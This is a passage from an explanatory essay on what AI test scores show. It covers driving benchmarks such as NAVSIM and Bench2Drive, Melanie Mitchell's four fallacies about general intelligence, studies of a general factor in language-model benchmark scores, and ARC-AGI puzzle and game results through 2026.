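Bench2Drive, also from 2024, is a closed-loop test in CARLA. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation (*iPad*, 2025). An older CARLA test used routes of 7 to 10 kilometres (*AdaWM*, 2025), and few models could complete them without errors. A car's driving score on a route is the percentage it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (× 0.6) and runs a red light (× 0.7) gets 42 points out of 100. Ten such collisions on a long route would leave it with less than one point, so short routes make it easier to tell weak models apart.

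Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods that had taken both tests, and found eight with complete scores. They compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical. It came to 0.90. By contrast, in a set of seven methods, plain distance from the human's path had almost no relation to the driving score. (They report a correlation of −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. A perfect predictor would score −1, since smaller errors should go with better driving.)

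The 0.90 correlation is impressive because it links a test on recordings of real streets to a test in a simulator. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 25 come in the same order on both tests. But the other three pairs are all among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores, and the rank correlation for those five alone is only 0.6. NAVSIM seems good at separating old, weak methods from recent ones, but much less reliable for choosing between the top methods.

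SafeDrive dropped the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. The cause was probably something that NAVSIM does not measure, because SafeDrive beat two methods that overtook it, VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, on NAVSIM's scores for progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and safe time gaps. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. The progress scores they report make this doubtful, as does their statement that the version of Bench2Drive in this comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

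NAVSIM's progress score was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, and its collision score was the worst, at 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 per cent for avoiding collisions, so they hardly differed on this measure, and its low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

Some of the disagreement is also noise in Bench2Drive scores. Wang and colleagues say that the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one trained model's score ranged from 69.5 to 74.3 when only the settings of the software that turns plans into movement changed. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt are 2.3 points apart, so their order could easily be luck.

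A newer simulator, HUGSIM, could make the comparison more direct. It builds realistic scenes from real camera images and lets the surrounding vehicles react. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses it to test planners trained only on NAVSIM's data, so the same trained planner can be scored on both NAVSIM and HUGSIM.

### What a good score is worth

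These results support the critics when someone compares two different systems by a single open-loop score, especially if both are already good. They support the optimists when a developer trains a larger version of the same model on more of the same kind of data. A developer can reasonably use such a score to decide which version to test next, but an outsider who reads that a new system set a record usually can't tell whether it relies on a shortcut.

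Outsiders can trust a score more if the model also does well in a closed-loop test, if it does much worse when someone blanks out the cameras, and if its lead over other models is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using at least one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts. It calls scores like NAVSIM's "proxy evidence".

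Improvement on a test may also be limited to what the test covers. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* describes a speed-scoring system with components that check for traffic lights and stop signs. Adding the system to UniAD raised the success rate on Bench2Drive's traffic-sign routes from 14 to 55 per cent. This is a real and useful improvement in the simulator, but it doesn't show how UniAD would respond to a wire hanging over the street, which none of those components check for.

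Even a perfect score would show little about rare events. Suppose a model made all 12,000 of NAVSIM's four-second plans without a failure, and the samples were independent and typical of ordinary driving. The tester could then be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, only that the model fails less than once in 4,000 plans, or about once every 110 miles at 25 miles an hour. Human drivers go almost 5,000 times that distance between reported crashes.

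Bench2Drive has more hazards per mile, since its routes total only about 20 miles and each contains a hazard. But those hazards belong to 44 types that its designers thought of in advance, and the long tail of rare driving situations may contain vastly more. The best method in Wang and colleagues' table still failed on more than a quarter of the routes.

Training data have a similar gap. Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving cover 5.6 million miles. At the average American crash rate, drivers would have about 11 reported crashes over that distance. A model that learns only by imitating these drives will have very few examples of experts escaping real danger.

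None of these studies compared models' test-score rankings with their crashes or requests for remote help on public roads. Codevilla and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a study with physical cars would be very valuable. Such a study would be hard to do for crashes, because each system might have to drive the tens of millions of miles that RAND calculated. Requests for remote help are far more frequent, so researchers could check much sooner whether test scores predict them, if the companies published the data.

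## 2021: Mitchell's case against a continuum from narrow to general intelligence

Driving tests at least involve something like driving. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* is about a larger inference, from success at one task to general intelligence. It opens with the self-driving cars that companies and newspapers had promised for 2020. Mitchell observes that none of the forecasts came true, and treats this as evidence that something is wrong with the way people predict AI.

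Mitchell then quotes Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who worried in 1984 that expectations were too high. He imagined funding collapsing five years later "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", every start-up failing, and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. Funding did dry up about five years later, and when Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to mention artificial intelligence in her job applications.

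Researchers call such a period an AI winter. An earlier one came in the 1970s, after forecasts like Herbert Simon's in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2006 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", summed up the field's first fifty years by saying that "AI was harder than we thought".

This history shows that AI forecasts tend to give dates that are too early, but it doesn't explain why. Mitchell expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but so far no winter has followed the missed forecasts for 2020. Riley (2026) said in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Mitchell, that interest in AI had exploded.

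### The monkey in the tree

Mitchell blames the overconfidence on four fallacies. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that progress on any task is progress towards general intelligence. Commentators hailed Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM described Watson, its quiz-playing program, as "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, was called a "step toward general intelligence".

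The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called this the first-step fallacy. In a 2012 article that Mitchell quotes, he defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their earliest programs, and that even a trivial improvement is therefore progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

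The monkey that climbs a tree does get a few metres closer to the moon, but climbing won't cover the rest of the distance. This is obvious because we know roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, whereas nobody knows how far an AI method can go or how far away general intelligence is.

Dreyfus wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky, and that talk of a first step assumes there will be a successful last one. He saw no reason to believe that AI was possible, and if it isn't, it makes no sense to speak of progress towards it. Mitchell, by contrast, says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 036*, an interview about the paper, that she thinks intelligent machines are very possible but very hard to build, and that the path to them might not be continuous. If she is right that they are possible, some narrow advances may well turn out to have been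 steps towards them, but it is difficult to tell which.

The term "first-step fallacy" came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation. In *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, Nirenburg (1996) credits him with the first sober assessments of that field, when others were enthusiastic. Bar-Hillel (1954) asked how much of a translator's work reduces to simple operations such as matching and counting, repeated perhaps millions of times. This is a good question to ask about any first step, because it separates the part of the job the step covers from the part it leaves out.

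According to Time's *Science: Translation Trouble*, Bar-Hillel gave up all hope of acceptable machine translation of literature, which he thought required cultural and artistic abilities that nobody could build into a machine. He aimed to translate technical prose instead. In 2021, Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Literary translation may be harder, but sceptics can also struggle to predict how much of human intelligence a task requires.

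### What the argument establishes

Mitchell gives the first fallacy only three short paragraphs and leaves some of the reasoning implicit. She holds that general intelligence requires common sense, and that programs can win at chess or beat people on a benchmark without having any. A win therefore doesn't show progress on common sense. If common sense is the hard part, most of the work toward general intelligence could remain, however many games programs win.

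Mitchell's argument is a strong objection to treating a win at Go as evidence, by itself, that general intelligence is near. Anyone who makes that inference needs to explain what carries over from Go to other tasks. But it doesn't show that nothing carries over, because a program without common sense may still contain a component that a more general system needs.

Mitchell's own history of the field includes the perceptron, a simple neural network. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. By 1970 the perceptron must have looked like no real progress towards general intelligence. Yet Mitchell calls it a precursor of today's deep neural networks, which recognise speech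 and label images. The perceptron was a step forward, and the Navy's mistake was to expect the other abilities to follow quickly.

Progress in image recognition similarly led to a useful driving feature. LeCun (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, recalls that neural networks took over image recognition in 2013, and that within a few years cars had automatic emergency braking systems that used them. But a car with automatic emergency braking and no other automated driving features is still at Level 0 on the SAE scale.

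Mitchell stated the fallacy more cautiously at a workshop in March 2021. The workshop summary, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), reports her argument that narrow and general intelligence may differ significantly, and that advances in one "may not apply" to the other. This version is easier to defend, and it leaves researchers to check separately whether each advance applies.

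### Why driving looked easier than Go

The second fallacy is the assumption that the same things are easy or hard for people and machines. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to make them perceive and move about as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

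His explanation was that seeing and moving have evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People see and move so well that they don't notice how much work it takes. A driver who steers through a crowd leaving a stadium may remember only that the traffic was slow.

Moravec's paradox helps explain why the first fallacy is tempting. Very few people can play Go at a professional level, while most adults can learn to drive. Someone who ranks tasks by how hard they are for people will conclude that a program that has mastered Go has already done something harder than driving. Ng's one-second rule relies on the same ranking, since it assumes that whatever people do quickly must be simple.

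However, the paradox doesn't provide a better ranking, and Mitchell lists how hard a task is for machines as an open question. One possible measure is the number of moves available at each turn. Rutt, her interviewer, put this at about 300 for Go, but said he had worked on a game with 10^60, which people can play passably after a dozen attempts. Counting moves also wouldn't help much with driving, because there is no list of legal moves and much of the difficulty is working out what is happening.

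Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who replied to the paper point by point, agreed that people underrate Moravec's paradox. But he argued that if chess and Go were easy for machines all along, mathematics and physics might be too. Another reader objected that Go has a finite board and a finite number of moves, while mathematics is open-ended. Progress in mathematics since 2021 has supported Ngo's argument. But it doesn't show that self-driving cars are close, because by the same paradox a machine could prove new theorems and still be bad at merging onto a motorway.

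### Names that promise too much

Mitchell takes her third fallacy from a 1976 paper in which McDermott mocked "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may come to believe that the program understands. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Programs have outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines said machines understood language better than people do. Mitchell argues that these tests measure very limited versions of the abilities they are named after, and that programs can often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the test. This supports her first point, because a narrow success under a broad name looks like a step towards general intelligence.

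McDermott's advice to use neutral names applies well to the driving tests in nuScenes. A model that received no camera images scored about as well at "planning" as leading models that did. If researchers had called the score "average distance from the recorded path over three seconds", fewer readers would have taken it as a measure of driving ability. Mitchell also mentions attempts to achieve "full self-driving" by redefining the term, and cites a news report that Tesla had told California's regulators that its product of that name could not drive autonomously.

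McDermott's test only stops people from taking a system's name as evidence of what it can do, since changing the name doesn't change the system's abilities. Mitchell agreed with Rutt that "fallacy" might not be the right word for this one.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell thinks most AI researchers treat the mind as a computer that takes in data and puts out answers. On that view, they need only enough hardware and the right software. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, once said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections. The biggest networks then had billions, but he said he was sure the hardware people would fix that.

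Against this, she cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that thinking draws heavily on the systems that control the senses and movement. On this theory, phrases such as "grasping an idea" reflect how people understand abstract things. She adds that emotions and social life seem closely connected to human intelligence. If so, engineers may not be able to build intelligence one task at a time.

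Mitchell told Rutt that this part of the paper drew the most feedback and most of the criticism. Some people pointed out that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed. Others said that a person is still intelligent after losing an arm but not after losing their head. Mitchell finds these arguments specious, and the version in the workshop report avoids these objections. In that version, nothing beyond the brain produces intelligence, but a brain is hard to understand apart from its body and surroundings. Hawking, for example, had a healthy body when he was learning about the world as a child.

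In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer considers this the weakest part of the paper. The reviewer argues that even if the body contributes to thinking, a machine would need only more computing power to make up for not having one, perhaps 2, 10 or 100 times as much. The reviewer also thinks Mitchell anthropomorphises machines too much, since a machine needn't share people's biases and emotions just because human reasoning is mixed up with them.

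A commenter on the review argued more convincingly that bodies matter because they let a learner experiment. A baby can see what happens to a block with and without a push, a clean comparison that hours of video might never contain. Similarly, driving models drift off course when they only imitate recordings, and improve when researchers let them drive and correct their mistakes. But the commenter added that an accurate simulation might substitute for a physical body. Self-driving cars already have bodies, although Mitchell says their interactions with the world are quite limited.

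Mitchell also told Rutt that self-driving cars need a deep understanding of people, including their motives and emotions. That may be more than driving requires. If Waymo's forecasting models can predict that a driver is about to pull out, there is no need to show that they also understand impatience.

### Common sense as the missing part

All four fallacies are connected to common sense, which Dreyfus called the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum. Mitchell says common sense includes enormous knowledge of the world and the ability to use it to recognise situations, predict what will happen and decide what to do. She thinks machines will need infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other living things, as well as the ability to form general concepts from particular cases and make analogies with past experience.

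Researchers have tried to put common sense into machines in several ways. In the 1980s, experts wrote rules for "expert systems", but these systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out knowledge the experts used without realizing it. Doug Lenat's project was an attempt to write that missing knowledge down as explicit statements, such as that nobody can be in two places at once, but Mitchell told Rutt that this hadn't really worked either. Deep networks learn from data instead, but often by finding shortcuts that fail when the situation changes.

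Daniel Dennett, another speaker at the workshop, defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do," according to Millhouse and colleagues. Driving seems to need this capacity. Most people who had never seen a trolleybus wire lying across a street would still stop, because they know that cables can carry electricity and that this one should be overhead. A car without such knowledge needs an example of that situation, a cautious rule, or a person to call.

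Mitchell says that "common sense" has become an umbrella term for whatever today's AI systems lack. If critics apply it to every failure, no amount of progress can disprove the claim that machines lack common sense, because some failure will always remain. The claim becomes testable only when someone names a particular ability in advance, such as opening a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle, which is one of Mitchell's examples.

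An apparent failure of common sense can also have a more ordinary cause. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discusses Mitchell's example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It drew one with an elephant and told her there was no elephant in it. Narayanan explains that the chatbot and the image generator were separate programs, so the chatbot had no access to the picture. He still thinks such isolation limits a system's common sense, but engineers can connect two programs without first understanding how infants think.

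### GPT-3 and the replies

Ngo thought Mitchell was wrong about GPT-3. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with nearly unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But GPT-3, unlike Deep Blue, was capable of few-shot learning, which means that a user could show it a few examples of a new task in the prompt and it would often do the task without further training.

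Ngo seems to be right here, because few-shot learning let GPT-3 do tasks it wasn't built for. Mitchell put GPT-3 in the same list as Deep Blue and Watson without discussing this difference. She can still say that GPT-3 fell far short of common sense, but a system can be a step towards a goal without getting close to it.

The LessWrong reviewer accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, and thinks researchers tend to fit their methods to particular tasks and then expect progress to continue at the same rate. But the reviewer also says narrow methods generalise a little. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also plays Atari video games, because a method that works for one game that requires looking ahead can work for others. This is good evidence that methods can carry over from one kind of game to another, but showing that they carry over to driving would need separate evidence.

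The reviewer guesses that GPT-3 is at about 1 per cent on a scale where chess is 0.001 per cent and general intelligence is 100 per cent. The reviewer is right that this is closer to 100 than to 0.001 in orders of magnitude, since 1 is a hundredth of 100 and a thousand times 0.001. But the 1 per cent is a guess, and nothing shows that each factor of ten takes the same effort. More importantly, placing chess and human intelligence on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell disputes.

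### What the late cars show

Mitchell's first fallacy doesn't explain the failed forecasts of self-driving cars by 2020 very well, since few of the forecasters seem to have reasoned from chess or Go. Her second fallacy explains them better, because the work left after a good demonstration included judgements that people make without noticing.

Another explanation is that reliability takes a long time to build, even when nothing fundamental is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the economic value of a system often depends on what it gets right 99.999 per cent of the time, not 50 or 90 per cent, and uses self-driving cars as its example. On this view, the 2020 forecasters saw cars that worked most of the time and expected near-perfect reliability to follow quickly.

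Readers of Dreyfus faced the same choice fifty years earlier, between two explanations of slow progress that are hard to tell apart from the outside. In the preface to *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote that Dreyfus took slow progress in AI as a sign of impenetrable barriers, when it might be normal in overcoming enormous difficulties. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already made fun of one supposed barrier, the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

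Both explanations are consistent with a self-driving car arriving five years late, but they predict different patterns of failure. If the main problem is reliability, failures should keep falling as engineers collect data and fix faults, and a fix should often help with related situations. If the main problem is common sense, fixes should help with little beyond the cases they were written for, and the remaining failures should increasingly involve new combinations of familiar things, like Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign.

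Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, which is some evidence against the strongest reading of Mitchell's view. In March 2026 she was still arguing that AI lacks common sense, according to KPCW's *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026). If she is right, a taxi service can operate without common sense, at least in a limited area and with remote workers to help when the car is stuck. But those workers may be supplying the common sense, and a car able to drive anywhere without them may need its own.

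### Mitchell's view in 2025 and 2026

Most of the examples in Mitchell's 2021 paper were systems that did one job. Language models have since learned to do many, and her recent work focuses more on how to tell what these models have learned than on whether a narrow success is a first step toward general intelligence. In February 2025 she published a two-part article in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, on the evidence for and against language models building internal models of the world. In an October 2025 post, she argued for going beyond simple accuracy when testing whether language models reason as people do.

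That December, in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, Mitchell (2025) discussed how to evaluate cognitive abilities in babies, animals and AI. The comparison makes sense because researchers can't ask babies how they reached an answer, so they have to design experiments that rule out simpler explanations. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discussed the same measurement problem and explained why she denies that AI thinks or reasons as people do.

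She now also describes AI as having "jagged intelligence", performing brilliantly one moment and failing in surprisingly simple ways the next. This description fits the evidence better than a list that puts GPT-3 beside Deep Blue, because it allows for a system that is broad but unreliable. It also makes her position harder to refute with another impressive result. Testing it would require measuring whether the failures are becoming rarer or only shifting to different tasks.

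Mitchell's disagreement with AI companies is now partly about what intelligence is. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), an account of a working group she helped convene that spring, she says that cognitive scientists see intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". She adds that achievements on benchmarks often don't hold up in the real world. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus similarly disputes the claim that general intelligence has already arrived, arguing that much of the evidence for it comes from benchmarks that test specific capabilities under controlled conditions.

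The broader definition matters less for driving, because driving is a task, though a difficult one. A car that drove safely everywhere would succeed even if it had no curiosity and learned nothing from other people. Mitchell's stronger argument against optimism about self-driving cars is the older one, that a system that scores well in controlled conditions may not perform well on the street.

Some AI researchers doubt that the supposed continuum has an end. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, ask whether humans are truly general and call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask how much closer Go brought AI to general intelligence. Anyone who called Go a step would have to name the particular ability it was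 a step towards, and show that Go players or Go programs are closer to having it.

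## 2020 to 2026: whether ability at one task goes with ability at others

Mitchell doubts that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Researchers can test part of this doubt by giving many AI systems a range of tests and checking whether the systems that do better at mathematics also do better at programming and history. If they do, a good result on one test is a reason to expect good results on the others.

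For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. People with better verbal skills tend to have better memories and spatial skills. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between tests of such abilities at 0.45 to 0.50. Charles Spearman, who noticed the pattern in the early 1900s, explained it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

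### A general factor from nine scores

Suppose that three language models take three tests, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Released | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 70 | 85 |

The average is 55 on every test. In maths, the models are −10, −5 and 15 points from the average, and in coding they are −25, 10 and 15 points from it. If x and y are these distances, the correlation is:

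r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

The top of the fraction is 250 − 50 + 225, or 425. The bottom is √(350 × 950), or about 577, so the correlation between maths and coding is 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.98 for maths and history and 0.84 for coding and history.

Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. It puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this example the first component gives every test a positive weight and accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, so it looks like general ability. (Factor analysis, a related method, tries to explain only the variation that tests share.)

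Three models are far too few for a real study, because the first component would account for at least half of the variation even if the scores were random.

### What the studies found

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public website and removed those that seemed too similar, which left 591. They used 12 tests, covering subjects such as arithmetic, history, health and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Their statistical model fit the data well only after they added a second factor for knowledge and reading.

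Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains in much the same way. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. Within each family, a model's general capability S rose steadily with the logarithm of C, the computation used to train it:

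S ≈ θ log C + ν

Here θ is how efficiently the family turns computation into capability, and ν sets its starting level. Each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount of capability.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on more complicated tests, in which a model works as an agent and takes many steps to finish a task. They fitted their formula to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted the score of the much stronger GPT-4. This is good evidence that scores on simple tests can predict scores on harder ones, at least among language models. Programming ability was especially useful for the prediction, so the prediction did not depend on the general component alone.

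The research institute Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits a curve for each test that converts a model's index value into an expected score. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

The model's capability is *c*, the test's difficulty is *d*, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if the old model's tests have become too easy.

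Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a general component accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests of agents and negative weight to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this second component, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

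Epoch AI later checked this by calculating separate indices for software and mathematics. Each keeps the tests' difficulty from the general index but recalculates the models' capabilities from tests in one field (*Domain-specific ECI*). *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models in most generations have been better at software than their general index would suggest. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since two recent models had a mathematics index within one point of their general index.

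*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one strong factor in the scores of 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an even stronger one in a small sample.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
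| Epoch AI | All with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages cannot be compared directly, because the studies used different methods and tests. For example, the five tests behind the 90 per cent figure do not include MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. The same paper found a correlation of only 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and a coding test, so a different choice of tests could have produced a weaker component.

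Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in 29 models. These factors still correlated positively with each other, and comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results to studies that don't meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the abilities that matter.

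### How release dates can create the factor

Suppose that a typical model scored 30 on every test in 2022, 50 in 2024 and 70 in 2026. Model A in the toy example would then be 15 points better at maths than a typical model from the same year, and no better at coding or history. Model B would be 15 points better only at coding, and Model C only at history.

If a researcher subtracts the typical score for each year, the three models score 15, 0 and 0 in maths, 0, 15 and 0 in coding, and 0, 0 and 15 in history. The correlation between any two tests is then −0.5. Each developer specialised in one subject, and the general factor appeared only because later models were better at everything.

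The real data have the same problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. But it warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

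Model size creates a similar pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between parameter count and general ability was 0.54, so size accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in general ability. The rest could come from better training data or other improvements that help on every test.

The general factor can still help with forecasting. If maths and coding scores have risen together for years, it's reasonable to expect next year's models to be better at both. But the correlation doesn't show that getting better at maths makes a model better at coding, and it could disappear if developers stopped working on one of them.

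Epoch contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, developers must work on each ability separately, but they fund work on many abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch thinks "Claudiness" is a little evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics.

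Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions called MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with each other. A model that handles this format badly could lose points on all nine. Many models on the website were modified versions of others, and the researchers screened them partly by how similar their names were. If several remaining models had almost the same training, the study contains less independent evidence than 591 unrelated models would provide.

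All 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling their factor "artificial general intelligence". They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that a model learned from material similar to the test.

AlphaGo could not have taken any of these tests. A correlation among language models is some reason to expect a model that is good at law to be good at history too, but it doesn't support any prediction about a program that only plays Go.

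### Puzzles designed to resist practice

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, distinguishes skill at a specific task from a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Chollet wanted to measure an ability that developers couldn't get by practising for a particular test. He warns that a benchmark made of many fixed tasks still measures skills and does not directly test how flexible a system is.

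Chollet's alternative, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to remove the top and bottom shapes. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

In a 2024 competition on the first version, the best program solved about 54 per cent of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 then solved 88 per cent of a different set of puzzles. When ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, released the second version in March 2025, leading systems solved only a few per cent of it. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent on version 2 and 97.5 per cent on version 1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

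The third version, from March 2026, uses games instead of fixed grids. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

The scores measure how efficiently a system plays. On each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions that a good first-time human player needed by the number that the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, the AI gets 25 per cent for using 20 and 1 per cent for using 100. A model that solved every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the human would score only 7.8 per cent, so a model with a low score may still have solved many games.

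The table lists scores on version 3 from March to September 2026. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Official | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
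| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official ("Standard") | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

In a July newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if the trend continued. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported Astra's score of 62.7 per cent. An October article in EconoTimes (2026) gives both of Astra's scores.

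GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score came partly from a lack of memory. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's settings kept that reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six.

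Chollet sensibly accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. In a test with Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had worked out a strategy for the first game, and it was useless in the second.

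Within six months of the March scores, a general-purpose model had come most of the way to human efficiency on the official harness and almost all the way on the other. These results are strong evidence against taking those scores as proof that language models couldn't handle unfamiliar situations. They are also better evidence of generality than a win at Go, because the games vary and the player has to discover the rules.

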